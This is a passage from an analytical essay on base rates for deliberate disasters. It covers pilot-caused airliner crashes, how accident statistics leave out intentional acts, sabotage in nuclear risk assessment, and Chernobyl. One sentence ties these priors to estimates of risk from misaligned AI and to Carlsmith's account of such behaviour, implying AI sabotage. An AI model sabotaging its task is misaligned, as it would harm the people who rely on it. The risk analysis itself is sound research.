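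The take-off was normal, but about three seconds after the aircraft left the ground both fuel switches moved to cutoff, according to OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off* (2025). The STAT Times reports that the switches moved within one second of each other. Fortune (2025) reports that one pilot then asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB did not identify the speakers and drew no conclusion. Around ten seconds after the cutoff the switches began to move back to run, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover in time.

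The exchange does not establish who moved the switches or whether he meant to. The pilot who denied it may have been telling the truth, may have lied or may have moved them without noticing. The pilot who asked could even have moved them himself. The return to run shows that somebody wanted to save the aircraft, but he could have been undoing a colleague's act or correcting his own slip.

A mechanical explanation also had some initial support. In 2018 the American regulator warned airlines that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches might disengage, according to Aviation World's *Preliminary Report*. A switch without a working lock is easier to knock out of place, though it would still be odd for two to move within a second of each other. On 29 July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism. They were still examining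 the complete thrust control module, which houses the switches, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The finding makes a faulty lock a poor explanation, but it does not rule out a fault elsewhere in the module or its wiring, and it does not explain why a pilot would move the switches.

Pilots' groups and the captain's family distrust the inquiry. The captain's father complained that officials visiting his home had implied that his son cut the fuel (The Express Tribune, *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews*, 2026). He and the Safety Matters Foundation have asked India's Supreme Court to supervise an independent investigation. They argue that nobody can trust the result without independent access to the cockpit recording (Mohanty, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*, 2026). The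 Federation of Indian Pilots opposed the release of an interim report (Lalitha, *Pilot body writes to DGCA, PMO objecting to possible interim report*, 2026). It also wants the AAIB to consider an American firm's findings (Jain, *Air India Crash*, 2026).

The government has made some concessions. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that the government told the court in July that investigators had run four simulations requested by one petitioner, and that the pilots' federation could submit material to the AAIB. But the government has not agreed to disclose the recording. The AAIB maintains that the law absolutely prohibits disclosing it to the public or to an outside committee.

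The AAIB has also carried out a psychological autopsy but has not said whose. Reuters reported in 2025 that an early assessment by American officials pointed to one of the pilots, and the AAIB replied that it was too early for definite conclusions. In May 2026 Insurance Journal carried a Bloomberg story that investigators were increasingly inclined to think a pilot had acted deliberately. These press reports concern an unfinished inquiry and are much weaker evidence than a published finding that others can check.

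On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost over. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reports that the government requested an adjournment of two to three weeks, which some coverage mistook for the time left until the final report. The AAIB had not published the report by late November. Until it does, sabotage, error and a technical fault all remain possible, so nobody has grounds to count the crash as deliberate.

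### Why findings drift towards "undetermined"

The AAIB told India's Supreme Court that its only aim is to improve safety and that it does not apportion blame or liability, as The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reports. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for accident investigations in civil aviation, defines their purpose in the same way. An agency can therefore do its job by establishing what a pilot did without establishing why, as the NTSB did with EgyptAir 990. This restraint is fair to people who cannot answer for themselves, but it is worse for safety. A better guard on a switch helps prevent slips but does not stop a pilot who means to move it, so regulators need to know whether the action was deliberate.

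Annex 13 also lets the country in charge control the evidence, because other participants can't release investigation documents without its consent. The China Eastern data came out only because American law differs. In a March 2024 email, reproduced in *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an NTSB investigator warned her Chinese counterpart that the agency must release its records two years after a foreign accident, even without a final report. She added that she would prefer the Chinese authorities to publish the data themselves. If the recorders had gone to a laboratory in a country without such a law, outsiders might still know nothing about the switches.

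Governments can have an interest in either finding. China Eastern and EgyptAir are state-owned, and a finding of sabotage would embarrass the governments that own them and license their pilots. Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the EgyptAir inquiry, then resisted a plan to hand the case to the FBI. The United States has an interest too, because a mechanical cause would have hurt Boeing. Critics of American findings can fairly point this out, but the interest alone does not show that a particular test result is wrong.

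The stigma of a deliberate crash affects both the evidence investigators can gather and the conclusion they reach. A pilot's relatives face the claim that someone they loved killed a planeload of people, and colleagues may see that claim as an attack on their profession. According to The Express Tribune, the AAIB told the court that some witnesses became "restrictive and non-responsive" after the media blamed the Air India pilots. Premature accusations can therefore leave investigators with less evidence and make an inconclusive result more likely.

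People who compile crash databases face less of this pressure. An Aviation Safety Network list, reproduced by Fortune (2022), classes EgyptAir 990, SilkAir 185 and Germanwings 9525 as pilot suicides, although the official findings on these crashes range from deliberate to undetermined. Anyone who counts such crashes has to choose between the databases and the official findings. The table is ordered roughly from the firmest official finding to the cases with no final finding.

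| Case | Deaths | Official finding | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanwings 9525 (2015) | 150 | France: deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot | No rival official finding |
| LAM 470 (2013) | 33 | Namibia: inputs by a person believed to be the captain, alone in the cockpit; Mozambique called the intention clear | No rival official finding |
| EgyptAir 990 (1999) | 217 | United States: the relief first officer's control inputs, for reasons not determined | Egypt denies a deliberate act and blames the elevator system |
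| SilkAir 185 (1997) | 104 | Indonesia: cause not determined | The NTSB favoured intentional pilot action; an American jury blamed a rudder part |
| Malaysia Airlines 370 (2014) | 239 missing, presumed dead | Malaysia: cause not determined, third-party interference not excluded | Theories include pilot action, an intruder and a technical failure |
| China Eastern 5735 (2022) | 132 | No final report | Flight data point to a deliberate fuel cutoff; the CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional |
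| Air India 171 (2025) | 260 | No final report by late November 2026 | Press reports suggest pilot action; the captain's father and an NGO want an independent inquiry |

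## How do accident statistics classify intent?

Several of the best-known sources of accident rates for commercial aviation exclude the rare crashes that a pilot caused on purpose, though the international definition of an accident does not require them to. Researchers who want a base rate for disasters usually take a published rate instead of compiling their own list of crashes, and they may wrongly assume that it includes deliberate ones. Violations usually stay in the figures, but they are mixed in with errors and other causes.

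### The international definition of an accident

The standard definition comes from Annex 13, the same set of rules that governs accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2016) reprints the wording. An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft, between the moment anyone boards intending to fly and the moment everyone has got off, that meets at least one of three tests:

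- Someone dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it or from its jet blast.
- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength or flight characteristics and would normally need major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

Under Annex 13, intent matters only in an exception to the injury test, which excludes injuries that are self-inflicted or "inflicted by other persons". Without that exception, a stabbing in the cabin would count as an aviation accident. The damage test has no such exception. The impact destroyed the Germanwings aircraft, so the crash was an accident whatever the co-pilot intended.

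ICAO's death toll for 2015 includes all 150 people on flight 9525, so ICAO does not apply the definition to exclude deaths that the co-pilot inflicted. A very literal reading could exclude them, which would make the crash an accident without any countable fatalities.

Investigators' practice also favours the broader reading. The BEA investigated the crash under Annex 13 and called it an "accident" in the title of its summary. The annex requires investigators who come to suspect unlawful interference to inform the security authorities, so it was written with such cases in mind. Boeing lists the exclusion of hostile acts as one way its own definition differs from ICAO's, which implies that ICAO's includes them.

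The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes air safety, takes the opposite view in *Sabotage/Intentional Acts*, which states that sabotage, hijacking and other intentional acts are not accidents as ICAO defines them. This fits the everyday meaning of "accident" better than the wording of the annex. The foundation nevertheless includes Germanwings in its count of fatal accidents.

### Codes for suicide and for broken rules

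After investigators classify an event as an accident, they must also state what kind it was. *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a guide from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), explains that the investigating country sends ICAO a data report containing an occurrence category. The category codes come from a joint team of ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government officials and industry leaders. One event can have several codes.

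Under the usage notes in ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), coders must file all suicides under "security related" and may not use "controlled flight into terrain" for intentional flight into terrain. Germanwings would otherwise seem to fit the latter category, which covers collisions with terrain, water or an obstacle without any indication that the crew lost control, because the co-pilot had the autopilot on until the end. The separation makes sense for prevention, because a better terrain warning helps only a crew that has not noticed the terrain.

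The security code covers criminal acts that result in accidents or incidents as Annex 13 defines them, so it treats a deliberate crash as a kind of accident. According to its usage note, such events "are not considered accidents by some organizations", but they are coded for prevention purposes because they cause similar deaths and damage. The international scheme thus gives organisations a common code for deliberate crashes and lets each decide whether to count them as accidents.

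Even a complete set of security codes would not isolate sabotage by operators. The examples under the code include suicide, hijacking, aircraft theft, unruly passengers and acts of war, so a pilot deliberately crashing an airliner gets the same code as a soldier shooting one down.

Violations have no category of their own. The other categories mostly describe what happened to the aircraft, so a knowing breach of the rules is classified by its result. The low-altitude category covers collisions during intentional flight near the ground, with examples ranging from search and rescue to "ostentatious display". The navigation category includes departures from a controller's clearance, whether the crew misheard the instruction or ignored it. The runway excursion category expressly includes both intentional and unintentional excursions. To find the violations, a researcher would have to read the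 investigators' account of each accident.

### What each organisation counts

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has four criteria for an accident: someone must have boarded intending to fly, the flight must be a normal commercial one, the aircraft must be turbine-powered and weigh at least 5,700 kilograms, and the damage must exceed a set cost or the aircraft must be a write-off (IATA, 2016). Germanwings 9525 meets all four, but IATA removed it under a separate rule that excludes unlawful interference on the grounds that it is a security issue, not a safety issue (IATA, *Safety Report 2015*, 2016).

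IATA did not apply that rule entirely consistently. In February 2016, it said it had excluded both Germanwings and Metrojet 9268 as deliberate acts. Metrojet 9268, an Airbus A321, came down in Egypt in October 2015 after a suspected bombing, killing 224 people. Two months later, in the full report, IATA said instead that it had left out Metrojet because the facts were uncertain and its experts preferred to wait for the final investigation report.

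Boeing and Airbus also leave deliberate acts out of their accident statistics. Boeing lists sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action as exclusions. It does not list suicide, but the Germanwings crash does not appear among its accidents for 2015. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which covers 1958 to 2025, explicitly excludes suicide.

In the United States, the NTSB's *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2015* includes suicide, sabotage, stolen aircraft and terrorism in its accident counts but excludes them from its accident rates. The glossary in the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* keeps this rule for data up to 2024. Someone who divides the NTSB's count by the hours flown may therefore get a higher rate than the NTSB publishes. *Review of Accident Data*, an archived NTSB page, lists a separate table of sabotage, suicide and terrorism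 involving air carriers from 1992 to 2011.

ICAO and the Aviation Safety Network, the Flight Safety Foundation's accident database, count deliberate crashes, but a crash they count may still be mislabeled. A table on the foundation's page, based on the network's data, shows five fatal accidents from sabotage and other intentional acts between 2013 and 2017, but none in 2013, the year LAM flight 470 crashed in Namibia.

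The argument for leaving deliberate acts out of accident statistics works well for a bomb in the hold but is much weaker for Germanwings. Airlines and manufacturers use these figures to find hazards they can reduce through design and training, and a single bombing can hide a trend in runway accidents. Security agencies also have their own reporting systems. In the Germanwings crash, however, the contributing factors that the BEA identified were medical certification, insurance and confidentiality rules, which are matters for the people who license and employ pilots.

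Security reports are also a poor substitute for the missing statistics. IATA's *Security Occurrence Analysis (SeOA) and Security Incident Reporting (SeIR)* (2026) prepares airlines for European reporting duties that apply from January 2028. It proposes 20 triggers for classifying an incident as serious, which would require a report within 72 hours. Sabotage is one trigger, but most of the others concern threats such as drones, bomb scares and attacks on airports. Pilot suicide is not listed by name. The reports are meant to alert authorities quickly, not to measure how often incidents happen per flight.

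### The death toll for 2015

Death counts for 2015, the year of the Germanwings crash, depend heavily on these rules. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2016) gives 474 deaths on scheduled commercial flights, including both Germanwings and Metrojet. IATA gives 136 without either crash and 510 with both. The Aviation Safety Network's preliminary figure was 560, according to 50SkyShades' *Despite high profile accidents, 2015 was the safest year ever* (2015). *On-Board Fatalities Plummet* (Werfelman, 2016) reports that Boeing recorded no deaths on board Western-built commercial jets and 16 on the ground.

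The table recalculates each total by adding or subtracting the 150 deaths on Germanwings and the 224 on Metrojet. The second column shows the figure each organisation used as its main total.

| Source | Published total | Neither crash | Germanwings only | Both crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 136 | 136 | 286 | 510 |
| ICAO | 474 | 100 | 250 | 474 |
| Aviation Safety Network, via 50SkyShades | 560 | 186 | 336 | 560 |
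| Boeing, on-board deaths only, via Werfelman | 0 | 0 | 150 | 374 |

Some of the variation comes from scope. ICAO's total covers only scheduled flights, for example, and Boeing's covers only larger Western-built jets. But when IATA and ICAO treat the two crashes alike, their totals differ by only 36, whereas counting the crashes adds 374 to either total.

Excluding deliberate acts changes the number of accidents much less than the number of deaths. *A look at aviation accident statistics*, from Airbus's report on the year, counts one fatal accident after excluding deliberate acts and calls 2015 the safest year ever by that measure. The Aviation Safety Network included the deliberate crashes and a wider range of aircraft, counted 16 fatal accidents, and reached the same conclusion. So the claim that flying was getting safer did not depend on the exclusion. But two deliberate crashes accounted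 for 79% of the deaths in ICAO's 92 accidents, and deaths are the relevant measure for studying catastrophes.

The effect on a rate also depends on what the rate measures. IATA recorded 10 jets destroyed or written off in 31.4 million jet flights, or 0.32 per million. Adding Germanwings makes it 11, or 0.35 per million. But IATA recorded no jet losses that killed passengers, so adding Germanwings raises that rate from zero to one in 31.4 million flights. A researcher has to add the missing crash to the count, because a percentage correction would leave a rate of zero unchanged.

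ICAO's published list is complete enough for this, but its codes don't help much. The 2016 report uses simplified categories that ICAO and IATA had agreed on, which put security events under "other". It lists the Germanwings crash as an Airbus A320 lost in France with 150 deaths, coded as "other". The Metrojet crash is coded as "unknown". A researcher who did not already know about the two crashes could not tell from the codes that either might have been deliberate.

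### Crashes without a finding

Inquiries into suspected deliberate crashes often end without a firm conclusion, and some statistics exclude undetermined cases too. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) excludes every event that ICAO's coding group has classed as missing, unknown or undetermined, until the official investigation settles the matter. Ten years earlier, Boeing still counted missing aircraft as accidents. Airbus has a similar rule for unclassified crashes.

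Air India 171 is the largest case affected so far. Airbus describes the crash in its review of 2025 but leaves it out of the analysis, and Boeing mentions it only in a note. Boeing counts 67 people killed on board in 2025. Including the 241 who died on the Air India aircraft would raise that total to 308.

Under these rules, an excluded crash can enter the record later only if it is found to be accidental. Boeing has only now added EgyptAir flight 804, which fell into the Mediterranean in 2016, because the coding group changed its category from "unknown" to "fire". If India's investigators attribute the Air India crash to a technical fault or an error, it will enter Boeing's and Airbus's figures. If they attribute it to sabotage, it will move from one excluded category to another.

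Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame a fault or a slip when a pilot crashed the aircraft on purpose. The crash then stays in the accident rate under the wrong heading. Published rates may therefore include some sabotage, but nobody can tell how much from the codes.

### Industrial accident databases

The European Union's database for chemical accidents, eMARS, comes closer to recording intent. Member states must report major accidents at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. EU law defines a major accident as a serious emission, fire or explosion resulting from "uncontrolled developments in the course of the operation" of such a site. The definition does not mention intent, so it can include a tank fire set by a saboteur.

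The authority that reports an accident to eMARS can select causes from a standard list. The human causes include separate categories for operator error, wilful disobedience or failure to carry out duties, and malicious intervention. These three correspond roughly to error, violation and sabotage, which the aviation categories do not distinguish.

The correspondence is imperfect. "Failure to carry out duties" could describe someone who forgot as well as someone who refused, and "malicious intervention" could be the work of an employee or an intruder. When a crew has been breaking a rule for years with its managers' knowledge, the authority may select disobedience, poor supervision or an unworkable procedure, and all three may be true. A count of the disobedience code is therefore likely to miss many violations, especially routine ones.

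France's environment ministry runs ARIA, a database that also covers many smaller industrial accidents and near misses. It includes sabotage and other malicious acts as well as accidents. Its analysts distinguish the immediate disturbance, such as a broken part or a wrong action, from the underlying causes in the organisation. This distinction can help prevent a repeat, but a wrong action can be either a slip or a knowing breach, and a researcher would again need to read the descriptions to tell which.

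Both databases list events, but calculating a base rate also requires the number of sites and the years they operated. Smaller events are recorded only if someone notices and reports them. Still, researchers can find some deliberate acts in these databases, which they can't do in Boeing's list of accidents for 2015.

### Nuclear risk assessments

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for counting alone to give a precise rate, so the nuclear industry also calculates one. Analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant's reactor core would be damaged. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. For each event, they work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core was damaged, estimate the probability of each failure, and multiply. They then add the results for all the sequences to get the estimated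 frequency of core damage.

In a simple sequence with invented numbers, a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its emergency generators fail to start one time in a hundred, and its last backup fails one time in a thousand. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or once in a million plant-years.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one already accounts for the failures that came before it. Analysts adjust for common causes, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake that can disable two systems at once. A saboteur is also a common cause, but acts deliberately and may choose to disable the generators because the backup is out of service. Equipment reliability records do not help estimate how often someone will attempt sabotage.

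For this reason the assessments usually leave out sabotage. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large American study of this kind, left it out. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission excluded sabotage from its safety goals for reactors, saying there was no basis for measuring the risk. The commission's guidance on these assessments still excludes deliberate security threats.

The omitted risk could be large or trivial. If someone attempted sabotage once in 100,000 plant-years and succeeded one time in ten (these numbers are also invented), sabotage would add 10⁻⁶ per plant-year, doubling the risk from the sequence above. If attempts were a hundred times rarer, it would add only 1%. The assessment contains no estimate of how often people attempt sabotage, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

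Security planners also use these diagrams of plant failures to identify the equipment that most needs protection. The diagrams show what a successful attack would cause, but not how likely the attack is.

The calculation includes operators' mistakes through estimates of how often a crew omits a step or performs it wrongly. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the commission also counts some intentional acts as errors, such as when an operator departs from the procedure because they believe another method is better, but it excludes malevolent behaviour. In principle, then, an assessment can allow for some violations, though its result is a single frequency of core damage that doesn't show how much they contribute.

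### Taking a prior from a published rate

Violations and sabotage therefore distort a prior in different ways. Published accident rates generally include accidents that involve violations, along with those caused by errors, bad weather and broken parts, so the total rate overstates how often violations lead to disaster but sets an upper limit. A rate that excludes deliberate acts sets no upper limit on sabotage. IATA's 2015 count of jet losses that killed passengers was zero despite one deliberate crash by a pilot, and it would still have been zero if there had been five such crashes.

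Such a rate excludes the flights that most resemble the behaviour Carlsmith describes. An estimate of the risk from misaligned AI based on it will still look well grounded, because the rate comes from millions of flights.

In aviation, analysts can correct for this by starting from a list that includes deliberate crashes, such as ICAO's or the Aviation Safety Network's, and sorting it by official finding. They should list undetermined cases separately so that readers can see how much the result depends on them. The size of the correction depends on the years chosen and on whether one counts crashes or deaths. Nuclear plant statistics can't be corrected this way, because the published frequency comes from a model that never included sabotage.

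## What share of air deaths comes from deliberate crashes?

Deliberate crashes make up well under 1% of recorded fatal accidents in American aviation, most of which involve small aircraft. They are also rare on airliners, but they account for between 8% and 24% of recent airliner deaths, depending on which disputed cases one counts. A deliberate crash usually kills only the pilot in a small aircraft but everyone on board an airliner.

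### All flying, mostly in small aircraft

*Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides* (Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues, 2014) gives a widely quoted estimate, based on a literature search and an analysis of accident cases. It attributes 24 of the 7,244 fatal accidents in the United States between 1993 and 2012 to suicide, or 0.33%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21% to 0.49%.

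The cases come from NTSB findings. For the first of the two decades, *Aeromedical Aspects of Findings from Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the United States* lists 16 suicides among 3,648 fatal accidents. All 16 were in general aviation, which covers private and other civil flying outside the airlines. We can therefore infer very little about airline pilots from the estimate.

That leaves eight suicides among 3,596 fatal accidents in the second decade, or 0.22%. A later review, *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi et al., 2016), cites 0.29% for the same years, which would mean there were only about 2,760 fatal accidents. Using that smaller total would raise the 20-year share only slightly, from 0.33% to 0.37%.

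Kenedi and colleagues searched medical databases, the web and aviation safety databases for cases worldwide up to April 2015, leaving out terrorism and military missions. They found 65 pilots who had killed only themselves and 18 murder-suicides, which killed 732 people. Pilots carried out 13 of these and passengers the other five. Murder-suicides make up 17% of the pilot cases, but this is probably too high for flying in general, because crashes that kill other people get more publicity and are easier to find.

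Both studies probably miss cases. Kenedi and colleagues had the impression that the NTSB identifies a suicide only when the evidence is incontrovertible. They cite an analysis of 37 cases that the NTSB had classed as suicide, in which 51% of the pilots had left a note. In the general population, only 15% to 38% of people who kill themselves leave one. Pilots may be more likely to leave notes. If they aren't, and if investigators recognise every suicide with a note, the roughly 19 notes imply between 50 and 127 suicides instead of 37. The same correction would raise the 0.33% to between 0.45% and 1.1%.

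British data suggest a similar or larger correction. In one series of fatal general aviation accidents, 0.72% were definite suicides and another 1.69% were probable suicides or involved some self-destructive behaviour. Vuorio and colleagues regard their figure as a minimum, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Suicide by Airplane*. Some accidents may also be wrongly classed as suicides, because investigators may suspect suicide more readily when a pilot had a history of mental illness or had taken drugs. Still, the highest national estimate in the review is 2% to 3%, for Germany, and the reviewers could not trace its source.

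### Deaths on airliners

The best-known figures for airliners come from a Bloomberg analysis that Insurance Journal carried in June 2022. It counted 554 deaths in four crashes since 2013 that pilots deliberately caused or were suspected of deliberately causing. That total matches the combined deaths on LAM 470 (33), Malaysia Airlines 370 (239), Germanwings 9525 (150) and China Eastern 5735 (132). For comparison, Bloomberg counted 1,745 deaths from pilot error, mechanical failure and other causes on Western-built jets from 2012 through 2021.

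The two figures add up to 2,299 deaths, and the four crashes account for 24% of them. But the China Eastern crash happened in March 2022, after the period in which the other 1,745 deaths occurred. Without it, the share is 19%. Official findings attribute only the LAM and Germanwings crashes to a pilot. Malaysia's investigators thought that someone had probably diverted MH370 on purpose, but did not identify who. Counting MH370 under other causes for that reason lowers the share further, to 8%.

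| Crashes counted as deliberate | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 554 of 2,299 | 24% |
| LAM, MH370 and Germanwings | 422 of 2,167 | 19% |
| LAM and Germanwings | 183 of 2,167 | 8% |

Bloomberg does not say whether the 1,745 already includes MH370. If it does, the calculation counts those 239 people twice, and the last two shares should be about 22% and 9%. The choice of cases affects the shares much more than this possible double count.

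More recent totals cover a wider range of aircraft than Bloomberg's, so they do not continue its series exactly. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 173 passenger and crew deaths a year from 2020 through 2024, or 865 in all. IATA (2026) counts 394 deaths on board in 2025, which brings the six-year total to 1,259. No full-year figure for 2026 is available yet.

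If the China Eastern crash was deliberate, it accounts for 10% of those deaths. Air India 171 killed 241 people on board, so the share will rise to 30% if India's investigators find that a pilot crashed it on purpose, and stay at 10% if they find a slip or a technical fault. A researcher who waits for official findings would count neither crash for now.

Shorter periods give even less stable results. Bloomberg noted in June 2022 that, if China confirmed the crash as deliberate, intentional acts would have killed more people since the start of 2021 than all other causes combined. That comparison covered about 17 months, and its result depended on a single crash.

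### The rate per flight

The share of deaths does not give a base rate, which requires the number of deliberate crashes per flight. Crashes are also a better unit than deaths for this purpose, because the 239 deaths on MH370 came from one event and the toll would have been much lower on a smaller aircraft.

The number of flights is known fairly well. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing data, reports 686 million departures by Western-built commercial jets from 1959 through 2014. Airbus, whose count includes some smaller jets, gives 30.7 million flights for 2015 and 35.2 million for 2025. If the average for 2015 to 2025 was 30 million a year, a figure that allows for the pandemic, the total since 1959 is about one billion.

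The count of deliberate crashes starts with six murder-suicides by airline pilots listed by Kenedi and colleagues, which killed 572 people. The list includes LAM, Germanwings and a 1982 Japan Air crash in Tokyo Bay. The Japan Air captain survived, and a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Kenedi and colleagues classify the other three, SilkAir 185, EgyptAir 990 and a 1994 Royal Air Maroc crash, as only probable. The Royal Air Maroc aircraft was a turboprop, so it does not belong in a rate for jets. Adding MH370 and China Eastern to the remaining five gives seven confirmed or suspected cases, and Air India would be the eighth.

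With so few crashes, chance has a large effect on the count. The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies. If the expected number of crashes is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. We can use this to find which values of λ are compatible with the observed count.

If three crashes are observed, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.62 to 8.77. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more crashes if the expected number were 0.62, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer if it were 8.77. Dividing by a billion flights gives the rates in the first row.

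| Crashes counted | Number | Rate per million flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Air, LAM and Germanwings | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0006 to 0.009 |
| The same, plus SilkAir, EgyptAir, MH370 and China Eastern | 7 | 0.007 | 0.003 to 0.014 |
| The same, plus Air India | 8 | 0.008 | 0.003 to 0.016 |

Seven crashes correspond to about one in 140 million flights, with an interval from one in 70 million to one in 355 million. This is probably the most useful estimate, because the flight data in the EgyptAir and China Eastern cases are hard to explain without a deliberate act. SilkAir and MH370 are weaker cases, and leaving them out would give five crashes, or one in 200 million flights. The interval covers only chance, not wrong classifications or deliberate crashes that investigators blamed on something else. The review found no deliberate crash by an airline pilot before 1982, although jets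 had been in service for decades by then, so the early record may be incomplete.

Around 4% of fatal airliner crashes are deliberate. IATA counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. That is about 25 times the rate of deliberate crashes. Deliberate crashes account for a several times larger share of deaths because many fatal accidents kill only a few of the people on board, while all four deliberate crashes in Bloomberg's count killed everyone.

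The share of deaths, like the rate, is uncertain because it is based on so few crashes. The 19% for 2012–2021 comes from three crashes that killed an average of 141 people. The long-run share would be about 5% if the expected number of such crashes in that period was 0.62, and about 41% if it was 8.77. This range understates the uncertainty because it assumes that deaths from other causes stay at 1,745.

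### How falling accident rates raise the share

Deliberate crashes can account for a growing share of air deaths even if they happen no more often than before. If deliberate crashes kill d people and all other causes kill a, the deliberate share is d / (d + a), which rises whenever a falls by a larger percentage than d.

By Bloomberg's count, other causes killed 5,005 people on Western-built jets in 2001–2010 and 1,858 in the following decade. Suppose deliberate crashes had killed 422 people in each decade. Their share of deaths would have risen from 8% to 19%, even though they were no more of a danger than before and flying as a whole had become much safer. If engineers eliminated accidents, any deliberate crash would put the share at 100%.

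Single years show the same effect. The LAM crash in 2013 killed only 33 people, but few other airliners crashed that year, so Kenedi and colleagues attributed 13% of the year's airliner deaths to murder-suicide.

Most of the improvements that reduced accidents help crews avoid unintended crashes. Airbus reports that fatal collisions with terrain became 87% less frequent per flight between the second and third generations of jets. It credits better navigation displays and systems that warn the crew of approaching terrain. Fatal losses of control fell by 91% between the third and fourth generations, which added software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude. The Germanwings A320 was a fourth-generation jet, but these systems do not stop a pilot from crashing deliberately.

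The hypothetical figure of 422 deaths in each decade is a simplification, however. Kenedi and colleagues list no deliberate crash by an airline pilot between October 1999 and November 2013, so the share for 2001–2010 was zero, and a fall in accidents alone could not have raised it. The fall explains why three crashes were enough to reach 19% in the next decade, but not why there were three crashes after a decade with none.

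### Are deliberate crashes becoming more frequent?

Deliberate airline crashes may have become more frequent, but the data do not establish this. Of the seven confirmed or suspected deliberate crashes of Western-built jets, four happened in 2013 or later, though that period had only about 380 million of the billion flights. The rate about doubled, from roughly 0.005 per million flights before 2013 to 0.011 afterwards.

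This could easily be chance. If the true rate had never changed, at least four of the seven crashes would fall in the later period about 24% of the time. If Air India 171 was also deliberate, the comparable probability is about 14%. Even these figures overstate the evidence for an increase, since the later period starts in 2013 only because the LAM crash happened that year. Investigators may also have become better at recognising deliberate crashes, which would raise the count without any change in pilots' behaviour.

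American small-aircraft data suggest the opposite. The NTSB attributed 16 fatal accidents to suicide in 1993–2002 and eight in 2003–2012. This drop could be due to chance. If each of the 24 cases had been equally likely to fall in either decade, the second would have had eight or fewer about 8% of the time. The total number of fatal accidents probably fell too, which makes the drop in suicides less remarkable.

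Some short-term increases may come from imitation. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* examined American cases after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the first year, a fatal accident was 3.68 times as likely to be a suicide as before the attacks. By the third year, the ratio was close to one. The first-year increase was statistically significant but based on only four suicides.

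Evidence for a similar effect after Germanwings is weak. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* found that three of 454 fatal accidents in the United States in the two years after the crash were suicides (0.66%), compared with six of 1,292 in the five years before (0.46%). At the earlier rate, we would expect about two suicides among the 454 accidents, so the apparent increase is about one extra case.

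Imitation among airline pilots would also make the rate calculated above less certain. The LAM, MH370 and Germanwings crashes happened within 16 months, and nobody knows whether this was coincidence. The Poisson calculation treats crashes as independent. If one crash makes another more likely, the seven crashes provide less information than seven independent ones would, and the true rate could be further from 0.007 per million flights than the interval suggests.

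## Did the Chernobyl operators deliberately break the rules?

The Chernobyl operators broke rules before the explosion of 26 April 1986, but fewer than the Soviet delegation alleged that summer. They probably did not know they had broken the rule that mattered most. Chernobyl is the best-known disaster blamed on violations, so the changes in the official account are a good test of how far to trust that kind of explanation.

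The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote both of the main international verdicts. The first was the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, written after Soviet experts presented their findings in Vienna. INSAG-1 blamed the disaster on a "series of wilful violations of procedure" combined with some features of the reactor. The group withdrew several of those charges in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. INSAG-7 also reprints a 1991 report in which a commission of the Soviet safety regulator compared the crew's actions with the written rules in force at the time.

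### A test of a safety system

Reactor fuel produces heat even after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep circulating water to cool it. If a plant loses its outside power supply, diesel generators take over, but they need time to start. The designers of the Chernobyl reactors proposed using the turbines to power the pumps until the generators were running, because a turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops and can generate electricity as it slows down.

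The test was meant to show that a turbine at Unit 4 could power pumps in this way for 40 to 50 seconds. The unit had entered service in December 1983 without passing it. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly, and engineers had since improved the voltage regulator. They planned to try again on 25 April 1986, just before the unit shut down for maintenance. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, said the crew felt extreme pressure to finish because the next opportunity was a year away.

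The planners treated the test as an electrical matter with no bearing on nuclear safety. The Soviet commission saw nothing wrong with the test's main idea, but thought the planners did not know how the reactor would behave under the conditions they were creating.

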